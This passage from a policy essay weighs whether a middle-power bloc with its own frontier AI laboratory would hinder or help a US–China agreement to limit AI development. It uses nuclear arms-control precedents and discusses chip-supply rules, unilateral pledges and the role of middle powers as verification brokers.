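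**A rule on supply** looks better suited to AI than it was to Trident. MIRI's proposal would deny countries outside the agreement advanced chips and the machines to make them. It would also forbid citizens and companies of member states to assist banned research anywhere, including by funding or teaching it. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink. In the table, the rule would move a bloc from the right-hand column towards the left, or below it.

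The rule would work well against an isolated country. Against a middle-power bloc, the United States and China would have to ask the Netherlands or South Korea to help cut off supplies to a project that their own partners, and perhaps they themselves, were running. An exemption for existing cooperation, like the one that saved the Trident sale, would defeat the purpose, because if Washington could go on supplying its allies' laboratory as it always had, Beijing would have the same complaint that Soviet negotiators had. The rule also couldn't take away chips that the bloc already owned or models that anyone could download.

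The remaining option is **a third state's own pledge**. Helmut Kohl promised in 1987 to scrap West Germany's Pershing IAs, and Douglas Hurd promised in 1991 to keep the British force to a minimum. A bloc could similarly declare that it would train nothing larger than some fraction of *L*. It wouldn't have to sign the US–China treaty, and neither the US nor China would have to count the bloc's systems on the other's side. Hurd's promise contained no number, but an AI pledge would need one. It would also need inspection, because satellites can't photograph a training run.

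Whether the bloc would agree probably depends on what it had already built. Kohl gave up little, but a government that had spent its share of $500 billion would give up a great deal. Leicht also wants members to commit most of their money irrevocably in advance, so that Washington can't tempt them to leave. That would also make it very hard for them to accept a ceiling later.

### The case that a bloc would obstruct limits

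Barnett gives the strongest general argument. He writes that an agreement could at present be built around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Restraint would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI, because an agreement would have to satisfy more governments. It would also become harder if countries became less clearly aligned with either leader, because the two could no longer bring their allies along. He lists both among geopolitical changes that would be difficult to reverse.

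An independent bloc with a frontier laboratory would bring about both changes at once, even if Beijing made no Soviet-style demand. American and Chinese leaders would each have to tell their public that they had stopped while someone else carried on. MIRI describes a common objection to its own proposal that countries may refuse to adopt a halt in the first place if they expect to lose their lead to less cautious outsiders.

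The bloc would have a respectable reason to keep developing AI. Its members would have built the laboratory because they feared depending on the United States, and accepting the treaty would mean accepting permanent second place. Mitterrand objected to much the same thing when two foreign governments discussed freezing France's 98 warheads. That freeze would at least have left France with a deterrent, whereas a bloc that stopped at 5 per cent of the frontier might think it had nothing worth keeping.

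MIRI replies that a coalition that controlled chips could make such a project slow, visible and expensive. The coalition would offer members shared computing power and safe applications. It would threaten outsiders with trade restrictions, sanctions and, if a project came close to superintelligence, cyberattacks or the seizure of hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, which weakens the case. It is also hard to picture the American and Chinese presidents jointly sabotaging a data centre in Canada or Germany, and the threat won't deter a bloc that doesn't believe it.

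This case is much weaker if the bloc never comes near the frontier, and Leicht himself expects that it won't. If the bloc's models were a year or more behind the leaders' and it had no chips on order, Beijing would have little to count under a US–China limit, and the bloc would pose little threat to Washington.

### The case that a bloc would make limits easier

However, middle powers could help with verification, which may be the hardest problem in a US–China agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies two questions about any international restriction: whether anyone could verify it, and whether states would accept the monitoring required. The US and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying in its data centres. Both might find inspectors from Singapore or Norway easier to accept.

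*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can act as brokers between great powers that can't verify each other's AI abilities or commitments. Because AI systems are opaque, governments come to rely on certificates and outside audits, which gives influence to whoever runs them. Brokers need expertise and a reputation for fairness, but they don't need a frontier model. Having one would probably hurt, because they would then be competing with the countries they inspect.

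Twenty-two leaders have already asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models crossed certain thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September 2026). The signatories included the leaders of Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission, whom Leicht considers the likeliest founders of a bloc. They would find it awkward to refuse inspectors after asking for verification, although the statement commits them to nothing.

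Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the statement as only a call to action, but possibly a sign that middle powers were learning to coordinate. Middle powers may do best with a limited task like inspection. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told GZERO Media that such groups succeed more often when they focus on a narrow issue and avoid confronting the great powers.

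Leicht also makes a more general argument for involving middle powers. He told 80,000 Hours that much of the risk of losing control of AI comes from bad policy decisions, and that a single volatile government is more likely to make a terrible one. If several governments could withdraw computing power or supplies, fewer extreme outcomes would be possible. But they could block a good agreement as well as a reckless project, so the argument supports giving middle powers influence only if they would mostly use it sensibly.

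Scher and colleagues give middle powers a small role in their draft agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, which could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues also think that having fewer parties would keep the agreement flexible. A Dutch or South Korean government might find its small role insulting, since much of the enforcement would depend on its country's exports.

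The two cases describe different blocs. One pools its money to reach the frontier and has good reason to resist a freeze, while the other sells machines, hosts chips and trains inspectors. The same countries could form either bloc. The June cut-off of American models pushed them towards the first, so Washington and Beijing have some influence over which one they would face. Britain and France were already committed to nuclear forces before SALT began, so the superpowers could only argue about how to count them. The middle powers have not yet paid for a frontier laboratory, and an offer of reliable access to models and a seat on the council would be worth more to them before they pay for one than after.
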